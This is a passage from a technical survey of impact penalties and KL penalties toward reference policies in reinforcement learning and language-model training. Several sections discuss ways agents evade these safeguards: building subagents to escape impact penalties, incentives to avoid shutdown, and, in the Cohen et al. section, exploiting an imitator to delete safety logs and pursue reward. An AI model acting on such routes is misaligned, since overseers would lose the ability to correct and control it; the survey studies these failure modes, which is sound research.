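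Lindner and colleagues, in their review of impact penalties, distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect being undone is a means to the task's goal or the goal itself. The agent should close the door it opened, since opening it was only a way to get to the shop, but it should leave the rescued vase intact, since that was the point of the rescue. None of the three baselines captures this distinction, because it depends on the purpose of the task.

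### Rewarding the finished task, or restarting the baseline

Krakovna prefers to keep the inaction baseline and prevent bad offsetting through the task reward, by rewarding the agent at every step where the task remains done. She argues that designers can't list everything the agent should leave alone but can reasonably be expected to describe what it should achieve.

Where that isn't possible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. On the vase belt, the reference would restart with the vase safely off the belt, so putting it back would count as a deviation. On the way to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the reference is still a house with its door closed, and the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. (Engineers later did something similar to language models, by replacing an old reference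 policy with a recent copy.)

Restarting the baseline at each reward works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the designer adds a small reward for leaving the house, to help the agent learn, the baseline restarts with the door open. The program also needs a rollout at each restart, because otherwise any harm already under way becomes part of the new baseline and the penalty doesn't count it.

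Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the finished task. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent earns rewards for them bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown.

The severity of the first of these depends on the deviation measure. On the vase belt, putting the vase back reduced the agent's penalty by only about $0.04\beta$ per step, so a slightly larger per-step reward for keeping the vase safe would prevent it. Such a reward would be far smaller than the penalty of up to $\beta$ per step for doing something irreversible. But under a measure that gave the rescue a deviation of 1, the reward would have to exceed $\beta$ per step. The agent would then cause another irreversible loss if that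 were necessary to keep the vase safe.

The shutdown objection is harder to avoid. An agent that has already collected a single reward of 50 points loses nothing if it is then shut down, whereas one that earns 1 point per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ would lose 100 points of discounted future reward.

Lindner and colleagues would instead give the agent a causal graph, which shows which events cause which others. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching its goal, but could undo everything else. This requires someone to have the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

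Naiff and Goel consider how old the change is. Closing a door a minute after opening it rarely does harm, but reversing a change from years ago can hurt people who have since made decisions based on it. They suggest that an agent might compare a short plan of $\tau$ steps with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have an incentive to clean up after itself within that period but not to reverse old changes. Harm that appears only after $\tau$ steps would still go unpenalized.

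The inaction baseline also complicates training because the penalty depends on how long the agent has been running, while standard algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the present state and action. Krakovna suggests either picking one reference state at random from a simulation of inaction, or applying a single penalty at the start by comparing simulations of the agent's policy and of inaction. The second option needs a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an ordinary inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

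### Inconsistent plans and subagents

Stuart Armstrong has argued that the stepwise penalty is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. The red light example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent measures a plan's impact by comparing the whole plan with doing nothing from the present moment on. While the car is parked, doing nothing leaves the pedestrian unharmed, so a plan to drive and then brake has less impact than a plan to drive straight through. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so driving straight through has no impact. While parked, the agent would therefore benefit from installing a device that forces it to brake later. If the agent instead adds up its stepwise penalties, its preferences don't shift in this way, but only because it plans to run the light from the beginning.

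Armstrong's other objection is that an agent can escape the penalty by delegating. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he imagines an agent that builds a second agent, or subagent, with the same goal and from then on does nothing itself. In a deterministic world, the actual state is then always the one that would have followed from doing nothing, so the stepwise penalty is zero whatever the deviation measure. The subagent can pursue the goal without restriction, as long as the first agent remains able to do nothing.

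The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never built the subagent. A measure of the world itself, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables, therefore counts the subagent's effects like any others. Measures of the agent's own abilities are more vulnerable. According to Naiff and Goel, a penalty for losing abilities still works when there is a subagent, but the agent can avoid a penalty for gaining them because the penalty counts only its own abilities. This matters for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes gains partly to keep the agent from resisting correction. The agent can avoid the penalty this way only if it doesn't control the subagent once the subagent starts to act.

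Krakovna replied that inaction rollouts account for some of this. A rollout that starts when the agent creates the subagent includes the subagent's later actions. The designer could choose auxiliary rewards that any active subagent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one just before the subagent was created. The agent would then receive a penalty for creating the subagent.

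Armstrong answered that this changes what the penalty restricts. In his example, one auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button. The original agent must not become more able to press it, so it must not learn to teleport, but the subagent only has to avoid pressing it and is free to learn to teleport. He also noted that a designer has to set $\beta$ low enough for the agent to do something useful, and that building a careful subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any ordinary useful action.

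Krakovna agreed that an agent can benefit from delegating, because of what she called the winding road problem. On a road with many bends, the agent may receive a new penalty each time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash. A subagent could steer without causing these penalties. The exchange is theoretical, and the agents in the small grid worlds could not build anything, so those tests are not evidence against the claim that delegation can help an agent.

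### When doing nothing is dangerous or unpredictable

The winding road, like the earlier motorway example, shows that doing nothing isn't always safe. The stepwise baseline is especially unsuitable for driving, because its reference at every step is a car whose driver has just stopped controlling it. The inaction baseline is safe if the car was parked when the agent started, but Lindner and colleagues note that it isn't safe if the agent took over from a human driver at speed.

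Rollouts have a similar flaw. They assume the agent does nothing after the action, so they penalize a robot that jumps for a fall it would have prevented by preparing to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. Experts could write a safe default policy, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Comparing each outcome with the state just before the action avoids having to define inaction. But a shutdown then counts as a large loss, because the agent was running a moment earlier, and this gives the agent a reason to resist it.

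In a chaotic world, any action appears to have an enormous effect. Naiff and Goel give the example of somebody lifting a finger, which changes the weather, which delays a couple by a few seconds, so they conceive a different child. A program that exactly compared the futures with and without each action would rate lifting a finger and blowing up a building as having nearly the same impact. No value of $\beta$ would then both allow the agent to move and prevent it from doing serious damage.

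Better prediction makes this problem worse, because a program with an excellent physics model finds a huge difference between the two futures, while one that can't foresee the weather finds none. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, because it would also be worse at foreseeing harm. Describing the world in coarser terms helps, but Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos can also affect coarse features, such as the weather in a given place. They add that sensitivity matters most for actions that nearly every task needs, such as moving. If firing a weapon has unpredictable effects, a heavy penalty on it barely hinders the agent's ordinary work.

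Lindner and colleagues propose using Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of individual futures. In one exact simulation, a robot's walk across the room may turn tomorrow's rain into sunshine. But nobody knows the exact state of the air, and averaged over all the possibilities, the chance of rain may be 30% whether or not the robot walks. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned this idea into a working penalty.

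### The stepwise baseline in 2025

Researchers have kept using the stepwise baseline despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopted it in 2025 because it doesn't repeatedly penalize the same action and always assigns zero penalty to doing nothing.

The setting comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. On the way, it can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. The table shows the share of trapped people that the agent rescued by the end of training.

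| Position of the trapped person | Task reward only | With the stepwise penalty | With the penalty and a term for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| To one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Among vats in a C shape | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Where a rescue needs a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 99.7% |

In the first world, the agent without a penalty saved almost everyone by accident, because smashing the vat was the quickest way to the goal. The agent with the penalty walked around the vat and left the person inside. The default includes anyone who is already trapped, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving them there. The last column adds a reward for actions that improve the trapped person's prospects. The program estimates those prospects using the same auxiliary values as the penalty.

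The penalty still worked as intended, raising the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5% in a world with a vat on the shortest route and nobody inside. But the added reward, not the baseline, got people out of the vats. These worlds also have no moving belts or cars, and the trapped people stay where they are, so the results don't show whether the agent would fix a harm it had set in motion itself.

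### Restoring a snapshot

Software agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, can often return exactly to an earlier state, which a robot can't do. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that saves snapshots of an agent's work and restores them on request. The saved state is used for recovery when something has gone wrong, and the agent isn't penalized for leaving it.

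Letting an agent go back to earlier snapshots encourages exploration, because the agent keeps its record of what went wrong and can try something else. In a Mario game, an agent that could go back scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Not all of the gain came from going back, because an agent whose game the system saved but never restored also beat the ordinary one, though by less. Guo and colleagues suggest that saving may affect the timing of the game.

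A snapshot covers the files and running programs inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The system can't snapshot a remote database, so it keeps a log instead. It records a row's old values before the agent changes them, and the key of any row the agent adds. To go back, it works through the log in reverse, restoring the old values and deleting the added rows. It refuses any request it can't undo, following the same rule that kept the resetting robot from cracking an egg.

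Restoring an old state can erase other people's work, depending on where they did it. In the sandbox, every file returns to its old version, including files that somebody else has since edited. In the database, the system reverses only the agent's own changes, so a colleague's changes to other rows survive, but a change to the same value can be lost. If the agent lowers a stock count from 10 to 8 and a colleague who has just sold three more lowers it to 5, the system undoes the agent's change by writing back 10, and the colleague's sale disappears from the count.

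Guo and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, since they guarantee consistency only if no other user affects the data that the agent can read or change. They guard against a similar conflict between copies of the same agent. If a database has no branches of its own, a copy that starts from a snapshot can't use the connection through which the original makes its changes. A colleague who connects to the database directly isn't restricted in this way. Guo and colleagues' database test replayed 50 recorded tasks without a second person at work, and measured a delay of 3%. Before overwriting a row of shared data, a system could check whether the row still holds the value the agent left there, and ask somebody if it doesn't. That check wouldn't detect an order that the colleague had placed after reading the agent's figure of 8.

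## Staying near a familiar policy and the cost in exploration, 2017–2026

A designer who uses an inaction baseline has to define what counts as doing nothing and predict the results. A reference policy avoids both problems, because the program can look up what a saved copy of the agent would do in any situation.

But the penalty applies to any change in behaviour, even one the agent could reverse at the next step, whereas the early return tests let an agent go anywhere it could come back from.

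### Measuring the distance between two policies

For a single choice among actions $a$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy goes left half the time and right half the time. An agent that always goes left has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the reference policy goes left only once in 1,000 times, the same agent has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. If the reference policy never goes left, the divergence is infinite. The divergence is therefore much smaller when an agent gives up a common option than when it adopts a rare one, so penalizing divergence discourages new behaviour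 more than it protects old behaviour.

The agent maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a language model, the "action" can be a whole text $x$. There are too many possible texts to sum the formula over all of them, so the program estimates it from the texts the model writes during training. For each text, it subtracts $\beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ from the reward. If the trained model is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a text, the program subtracts about $4.6\beta$.

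### Why language-model training adopted the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty, if one text has the highest reward, the best policy is to write that text every time. They call this distribution collapse. The objective would favour repeating a single answer even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly and the model had explored every possible text. Researchers had seen milder versions in translation, summarization and dialogue, where models trained for reward became less fluent and less varied.

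Jaques and colleagues used the penalized objective in 2017, calling it "conservative fine-tuning". Ziegler and colleagues made it part of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2019. In that method, people compare pairs of texts, a second model learns to predict which text they prefer, and the language model trains with those predictions as its reward. The KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, which had already learned to write fluently.

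Engineers can also keep a model close to the reference model without a penalty. Training begins at the reference model, so they can stop before the model has moved far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

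$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives $r(x) = \beta\log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

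Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior belief to a posterior one. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the evidence, so $\pi^*$ moves further from the prior. Lindner and colleagues gave $\beta$ the same Bayesian interpretation for impact penalties.

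No reward can make the optimal model write a text to which the reference model gives zero probability, just as a Bayesian update cannot raise a prior of zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly argue in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a method whose target is a reweighted copy of a frozen reference can preserve or reweight only the kinds of behaviour already in the reference.

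They also show that staying close to a target policy can preserve old behaviour. Their mathematical model has one cluster of old behaviour and one of new. Training only on examples of the new behaviour drives the share of the old one to zero, even if the policy already represents both perfectly, because the examples include none of the old behaviour. Minimizing the KL divergence from the agent's policy to a target that includes both clusters keeps the old one. The result applies to idealized distributions and depends on someone having included the old behaviour in the target.

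The Bayesian view separates failures caused by a wrong target $\pi^*$ from failures to reach a correct one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little help in choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference.

### A rare action with a large reward

Both failures can occur with a single rare action. Suppose the reference policy takes one action with probability 0.001, and that action earns 1 point more than the others, which all earn the same. The odds of taking it under $\pi^*$ are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the odds under the reference policy.

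| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Best probability of the rare action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.957 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.007 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal agent takes the better action almost every time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it almost never does, even though its estimate of the action's value is exact. Taking the action 95.7% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 6.4, and therefore a penalty of 3.2 points for a gain of less than 1. The useful range of $\beta$ is again narrow. The two actions are equally likely at about 0.145, and doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to make the better action unlikely.

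These probabilities describe the end of successful training. The agent must first find the action, which takes 1,000 draws on average if it samples from the reference policy. It has a 37% chance of not finding the action in 1,000 draws. If the reward depends on two such choices in a row, the average is a million attempts. So $\beta = 0.1$ sets the right target here, but a training run of a few hundred draws will probably not reach it.

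The penalty doesn't cause that wait. An unpenalized agent that starts from the same policy waits just as long for its first success, and may wait longer. Suppose the reference policy splits the remaining probability equally between two ordinary actions, one worth 0.2 points and the other worth nothing, and the agent treats an untried action as worth nothing. Without a penalty, training moves all the probability to the action worth 0.2 points, and the agent stops trying anything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty still keeps the agent from using the rare, better action much, but it holds that action's probability at about 0.0008, so the average wait rises only to about 1,250 draws.

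### Learning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as past medical treatments or journeys by human drivers, and can't try anything out during training. Staying near familiar behaviour is easier to justify in this setting.

Agents that learn $Q$-values update $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose an agent learns only from recorded data, which includes a next action worth 5 points. Another action is worth 2 but never appears in the data, and the network estimates its value at 8. The update uses that estimate because it is the highest, and the error spreads back to earlier states. Trying the second action would yield 2 points and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to recorded data cannot try it.

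*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) reverses a common method for encouraging exploration. Exploring agents often receive a bonus $b(s,a)$ that is high for unfamiliar actions. Here the program subtracts that bonus inside the maximum, giving $r + \gamma\max_{a'}(Q(s',a') - b(s',a'))$. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would change almost nothing, because every recorded action is familiar and has a bonus near zero. If the bonus for the unrecorded action is 4, its estimate falls from 8 to 4, and the maximum selects the recorded action instead.

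The connection with KL penalties is exact in one limiting case. Let $\pi_b$ be a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta b(s,a)/\tau}$, so that unfamiliar actions are unlikely. If at least one action has a bonus of zero, then as the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero,

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) \to \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b(s,a)].$$

A penalty for departing from familiar behaviour thus becomes a subtracted exploration bonus.

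The method needs a way to recognize unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus, but it barely distinguished recorded actions from random ones. They replaced it with an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the recorded actions, and used its error as the bonus. Across 12 sets of walking and running data, their agent averaged 50.3 points, compared with 52.3 for the best earlier method and 25.0 for plain imitation. On 12 sets of data from a simulated hand, it averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for the same earlier method. These averages are somewhat inflated because they picked the bonus strengths that gave the best results in each group.

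The agent's results still depended heavily on the recorded data. A one-legged hopping robot scored 11.7 after learning from random movements, 55.9 after learning from a mediocre policy's movements, and 111.6 when the data also included movements from a near-expert policy. But a running robot scored 28.6 after learning from random movements, while imitating them scored 2.1. An agent that stays within recorded actions can therefore outperform the policy that produced them, because it can combine the better actions and leave out the rest.

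### A reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, go further and reward familiarity itself. Their agent keeps a running model $p_\theta$ of the states it has visited in the current episode. On reaching state $s_t$, it receives

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

which is higher for more familiar states. The program then updates the model to include the new state. The reference here is a distribution over states and not a policy, and it changes at every step.

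In a static world, such an agent may stay where it is, and Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that an easy low-surprise policy may exist there. They designed the method for unstable worlds, where new things happen whatever the agent does. In their example, a robot stands outside in changing weather. Building a shelter takes it through unfamiliar states, but afterwards it sees the same walls every day.

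Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of weather, so the robot loses $\log 10$, or 2.3, points for each step outside. Building the shelter takes ten steps, each with a probability of 0.001 under the robot's model, and the robot loses 6.9 points on each. Inside, each observation has a probability of 0.9, and the robot loses about 0.1 points per step. Over 100 steps, it loses 230 points by staying outside and about 79 by building. Over 25 steps, it loses 58 by staying outside and 71 by building. The agent therefore accepts the early surprise of building only if the episode lasts at least 31 steps, long enough for the smaller losses inside to make up for it.

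For this to work, the agent has to plan for changes in its own model, so Berseth and colleagues give the policy the model's current parameters and the time step as inputs. In one test world, enemies chase the agent through a house where the doors are in new places each episode. The agent has to pass through unfamiliar surroundings to reach a room the enemies can't enter. With no task reward, agents trained this way also learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

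The calculation shows why a trained agent would leave familiar states, but not how it first learns that a shelter helps. It learns this partly because an unstable world forces new experiences on it. The reward could also lead an agent to interfere with others. In the video game Doom, the agents learned to shoot the enemies who threw fireballs at them. A household robot with this reward could earn more of it by stopping people from moving things around.

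### Keeping, weakening or removing the penalty

Engineers often pretrain a robot controller on recorded data and then let it continue learning from its own experience. The pretrained policy is useful at first, but the aim is to improve on it. In experiments with simulated robots, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, compared a fixed KL penalty, no KL penalty and one that fades away. The fading penalty starts at strength $\beta_0$ and decreases in a straight line:

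$$\beta_t = \beta_0\max\left(1 - \frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\,0\right).$$

After $T_{\text{KL}}$ steps, the agent is free of the reference policy.

On all three tasks in this comparison, the success of the agent without a penalty dropped sharply early on. The fixed penalty reduced this drop but could also limit final success, especially where the pretrained policy was not already strong. The fading penalty most consistently did well on both measures.

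Related tests measured the effects of the same choice. They penalized the policy for assigning low probability to the recorded actions, rather than for KL divergence from the pretrained policy. Final success is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the early drop is in percentage points over the first 100,000 steps.

| Penalty | Kitchen task: final success | Kitchen task: early drop | Pen task: final success | Pen task: early drop |
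|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1), fixed | 96 | 68 | 97 | 57 |
| Weak (1), fading to 0 | 99 | 69 | 95 | 62 |
| Strong (10), fixed | 57 | 22 | 93 | 7 |
| Strong (10), fading to 0 | 99 | 11 | 98 | 15 |
| Fading KL penalty | 100 | 6 | 100 | 14 |

A weak penalty did little to prevent the early drop, whether it was fixed or faded. On the kitchen task, the agent's final success was 42 points lower with a strong fixed penalty than with a strong penalty that faded. On the pen task, it was only 5 points lower, and the strong fixed penalty gave the smallest early drop. The comparison between the last row and the others isn't fully controlled, because the others used the recorded data throughout and treated the value estimates differently.

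Cho and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps because the pretrained value estimates are most reliable near the pretrained policy. They also derive a limit on the total performance lost over training, which holds under assumptions about how quickly changes in the policy alter the states that the agent visits:

$$\text{total loss} \leq T_1\Delta_{\text{off}} + C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t} + \text{loss after the penalty ends}.$$

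Here $T_1$ is the number of steps with the penalty, $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is how much worse the pretrained policy is than the best one, $\delta_t$ is the KL divergence allowed at step $t$, and $C$ depends on the problem. The first term is the performance lost by staying near an inferior reference, which grows with how much worse the reference is and how long the policy stays near it.

Consistent with this account, the penalty prevented more of the early drop when the pretrained policy was good. On a door-opening task where the policy began with 26% success, success fell to zero at some point even with the penalty, then rose to 100%. Across six tasks, the full method averaged 96% final success, against 84% for the best of the other methods. Its average early drop was 12 points, compared with 24 to 47 for five other methods. Cho and colleagues picked the best settings for each task from a small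 grid, which probably helped. However, they report that moderate changes to the penalty's strength and duration made little difference.

Cho and colleagues also measured how much the penalty limited exploration by counting how often, on another kitchen task, the agent entered states that a detector rated as unlike the recorded data. Early in training, the rate was 44% with the KL penalty and 77% with a fading penalty on recorded actions. The agent with the KL penalty also had a smaller early drop in performance, 3 points compared with 58. They treat this as an association and not as proof that unfamiliar states caused the drop.

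Removing the penalty didn't make the agent explore well. On a task that required moving an object to a target, pretraining had produced almost no successes, so the KL penalty was set to zero. The success rate stayed near zero for every method tested. In a very large maze with a reward only at the goal, an agent trained with a fading penalty finished below its starting success rate, and a fixed penalty didn't significantly improve the final result. As with the rare action, the agents probably found too few rewards to learn from, and changing $\beta$ doesn't add rewards.

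### Relying on a safe controller in little-visited states

A fading schedule relaxes the penalty everywhere at once, even though an agent may have mastered some situations and never met others. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, make the influence of the reference depend on the state. Their system mixes the actions of two controllers:

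$$a(s) = w(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}(s) + (1-w(s))\,a_{\text{RL}}(s).$$

The safe controller uses an approximate model of the world to predict several steps ahead and choose actions that stay within safety limits. The other controller learns by reinforcement. The weight $w(s)$ is between 0 and 1.

The average action is the same as under a squared penalty of strength $\beta = w/(1-w)$ for departing from the safe action. A weight of 0.99 gives a $\beta$ of 99, and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.25, the value in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the agent stopped one fifth short of the best point.

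The weight on the safe policy starts near 1 in every state. A network then learns the weight that gives the mixed action the highest estimated value. The weight tends to fall first in states that the agent visits often, because these often have more influence on the network's updates, even though the network doesn't count visits. If the learned policy becomes optimal and the safe policy isn't, the best weight is 0 and the safe policy no longer affects the agent, whereas a fixed penalty would keep pulling the agent back toward it.

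Tian and colleagues tested the mixed system on two simulations of blood-sugar control, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. It had no failures in the first 100 training episodes on any problem. An ordinary learning agent failed in an average of 19 of those episodes on the easier blood-sugar problem and 99 on the reactor. After training, the mixed system outperformed the safe controller on all four problems and the ordinary agent on all except pole balancing.

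This safety depends on the reference being competent where the agent isn't. Tian and colleagues varied two properties of the simulated patient while keeping the safe controller's assumed values fixed. The system tolerated large errors, but began to fail when both properties were at or below about three eighths of the assumed values. In the worst cases, all of the first 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused these failures, and the system relied on it most at the start, before the learning controller could correct it. Mixing actions can also go wrong when both controllers are right, as when one steers to the left of a tree, the other steers to the right, and the average of the two hits the tree.

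### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

A language model's reference is usually just an earlier version of the same model, with no separate safety model to guide it in unfamiliar situations, where its predictions may be uncertain. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) therefore weakens the penalty only where the reference is uncertain.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, learned to add numbers by writing out each step. It was first taught sums with numbers of up to $N$ digits, then trained on longer ones using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most of the procedure stayed the same for longer numbers, but at a few points the model had to handle an extra digit that it had never seen in the first stage of training, and it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was.

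Vassoyan and colleagues call a token critical if an error there almost always makes the final answer wrong and the pretrained model is much less certain there than elsewhere. (A token is a unit of text, in this case a single character.) An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes at critical tokens as it does at any others, even though the pretrained model's usual output there is the mistake that training has to correct.

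Their version multiplies the penalty at each point by the pretrained model's certainty raised to a power $k$. The certainty is

$$c = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible. It is 1 if the model gives all its probability to one character, and 0 if it considers every character equally likely. Suppose the certainty is 0.99 at an ordinary character and 0.86 at a critical one, which is about the gap they measured for a model trained on up to seven digits. With $k = 10$, the penalty keeps 90% of its strength at the ordinary character but only 22% at the critical one.

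On eight-digit sums, the model with the adjusted penalty learned substantially better than the one with the ordinary penalty. Its probability of writing the correct character at critical points rose and stayed high. With the ordinary penalty, that probability often rose and then fell back to where it had started. The adjusted penalty worked better over a wide range of values of $k$.

This is direct evidence that a reference policy can hold back learning where the model most needs to change, but it comes from one small model on one kind of arithmetic problem. Other errors were harder to correct. Models already trained on longer numbers began with better results but levelled off during reinforcement learning, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in copying or repeating characters, not at critical tokens.

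The adjustment also depends on the pretrained model being unsure when it is wrong, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address overconfidence. Suppose the rare-action example has only two actions, so the reference policy takes the worse one 99.9% of the time. Its certainty is then about 0.99. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the adjustment raises the optimal probability of the better action only from 0.007 to 0.009.

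## When closeness to the reference misleads, 2021–2026

Robot policies fitted to demonstrations are also often overconfident from the start. Replacing such a reference with a newer copy made in the same way would not fix the fault, because the reference is not outdated.

### False certainty away from the demonstrations

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied reference policies that a neural network learns from an expert's recorded movements. In each state, the network predicts an average action $\mu_0$ and a spread $\sigma_0$ around it. If the agent's own average and spread are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the KL divergence for one joint is

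$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the agent's average action differs from the reference's by 0.5, and the agent's spread is 0.1. If the reference's spread is 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6. If it is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300, and the penalty pulls the agent's average towards the reference 2,500 times as hard.

A tight spread makes sense in states the expert visited, where the average action is good. In other states the network has little basis for its predictions, so the spread should be wide. But training only fits the network to the expert's actions in the recorded states, and nothing keeps the spread wide outside them. Rudner and colleagues found that it fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations and kept falling as training continued, so the penalty was strongest where the reference was least useful.

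To check that the spread causes the trouble, the researchers changed only the reference's variance (the square of the spread) and kept its average actions fixed at a level that earned 60% of the best performance. Smaller variances made the penalty explode and slowed or stopped learning.

Their fix replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded data. The agent then stays close to the expert in familiar states and explores more freely elsewhere. The agent reached a stable 90% success rate on a simulated door-opening task within 100,000 interactions, while the best earlier method needed four times as many.

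In the most convincing test on that task, every reference had the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with spreads from neural networks, including ensembles, reached at most 20% success and then got worse. The agent trained with the Gaussian process's spread reached nearly 100%. The neural networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum variance isn't enough to prevent the failure.

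The repair adds computing time. A round of training took 12 seconds without it, 16 seconds with it when using 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds when using 15,000. Rudner and colleagues compared the two amounts of data on a running task, and the smaller set worked just as well.

### Acts that the trusted person would never take

A wide spread means a mild penalty, which is useful if the unfamiliar action is harmless. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the action is harmful. The reference in the paper is an imitator, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. An imitator that has seen limited data can't rule out everything the person would refuse to do, so it gives such actions some probability, and the agent can exploit this.

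Suppose the person would never delete the safety logs, but the imitator puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. An agent that deletes them with that same probability has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person. Even if the agent always deletes them, its divergence from the imitator is only 6.9 nats. Training teaches the imitator to assign high probability to what the person does, but this doesn't ensure that the person would be likely to do what the agent does.

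Cohen and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps with this problem for an idealized imitator that starts with every computable rule the person might be following and gives more weight to shorter rules. For any rule that fits the data, there is another that prescribes the same behavior until some event $E$ happens, and then collecting as much reward as possible. If $E$ has never happened, the two rules have made identical predictions, so the data can't separate them.

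If the second rule takes $\Delta$ more bits to write down, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first rule's weight. When $E$ happens, the agent can switch to seeking reward, and the total KL divergence over the rest of its life is at most about $\Delta\log 2$. With $\Delta = 20$, that fraction of the weight is about one in a million and the divergence is under 14. If $\beta = 0.1$, the agent loses about 1.4 points once and is then free to pursue the reward. More data includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event still missing takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues show that this length grows extremely slowly.

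Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. The researchers couldn't find a good fixed $\beta$, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high reward or never started learning. Instead, they gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation.

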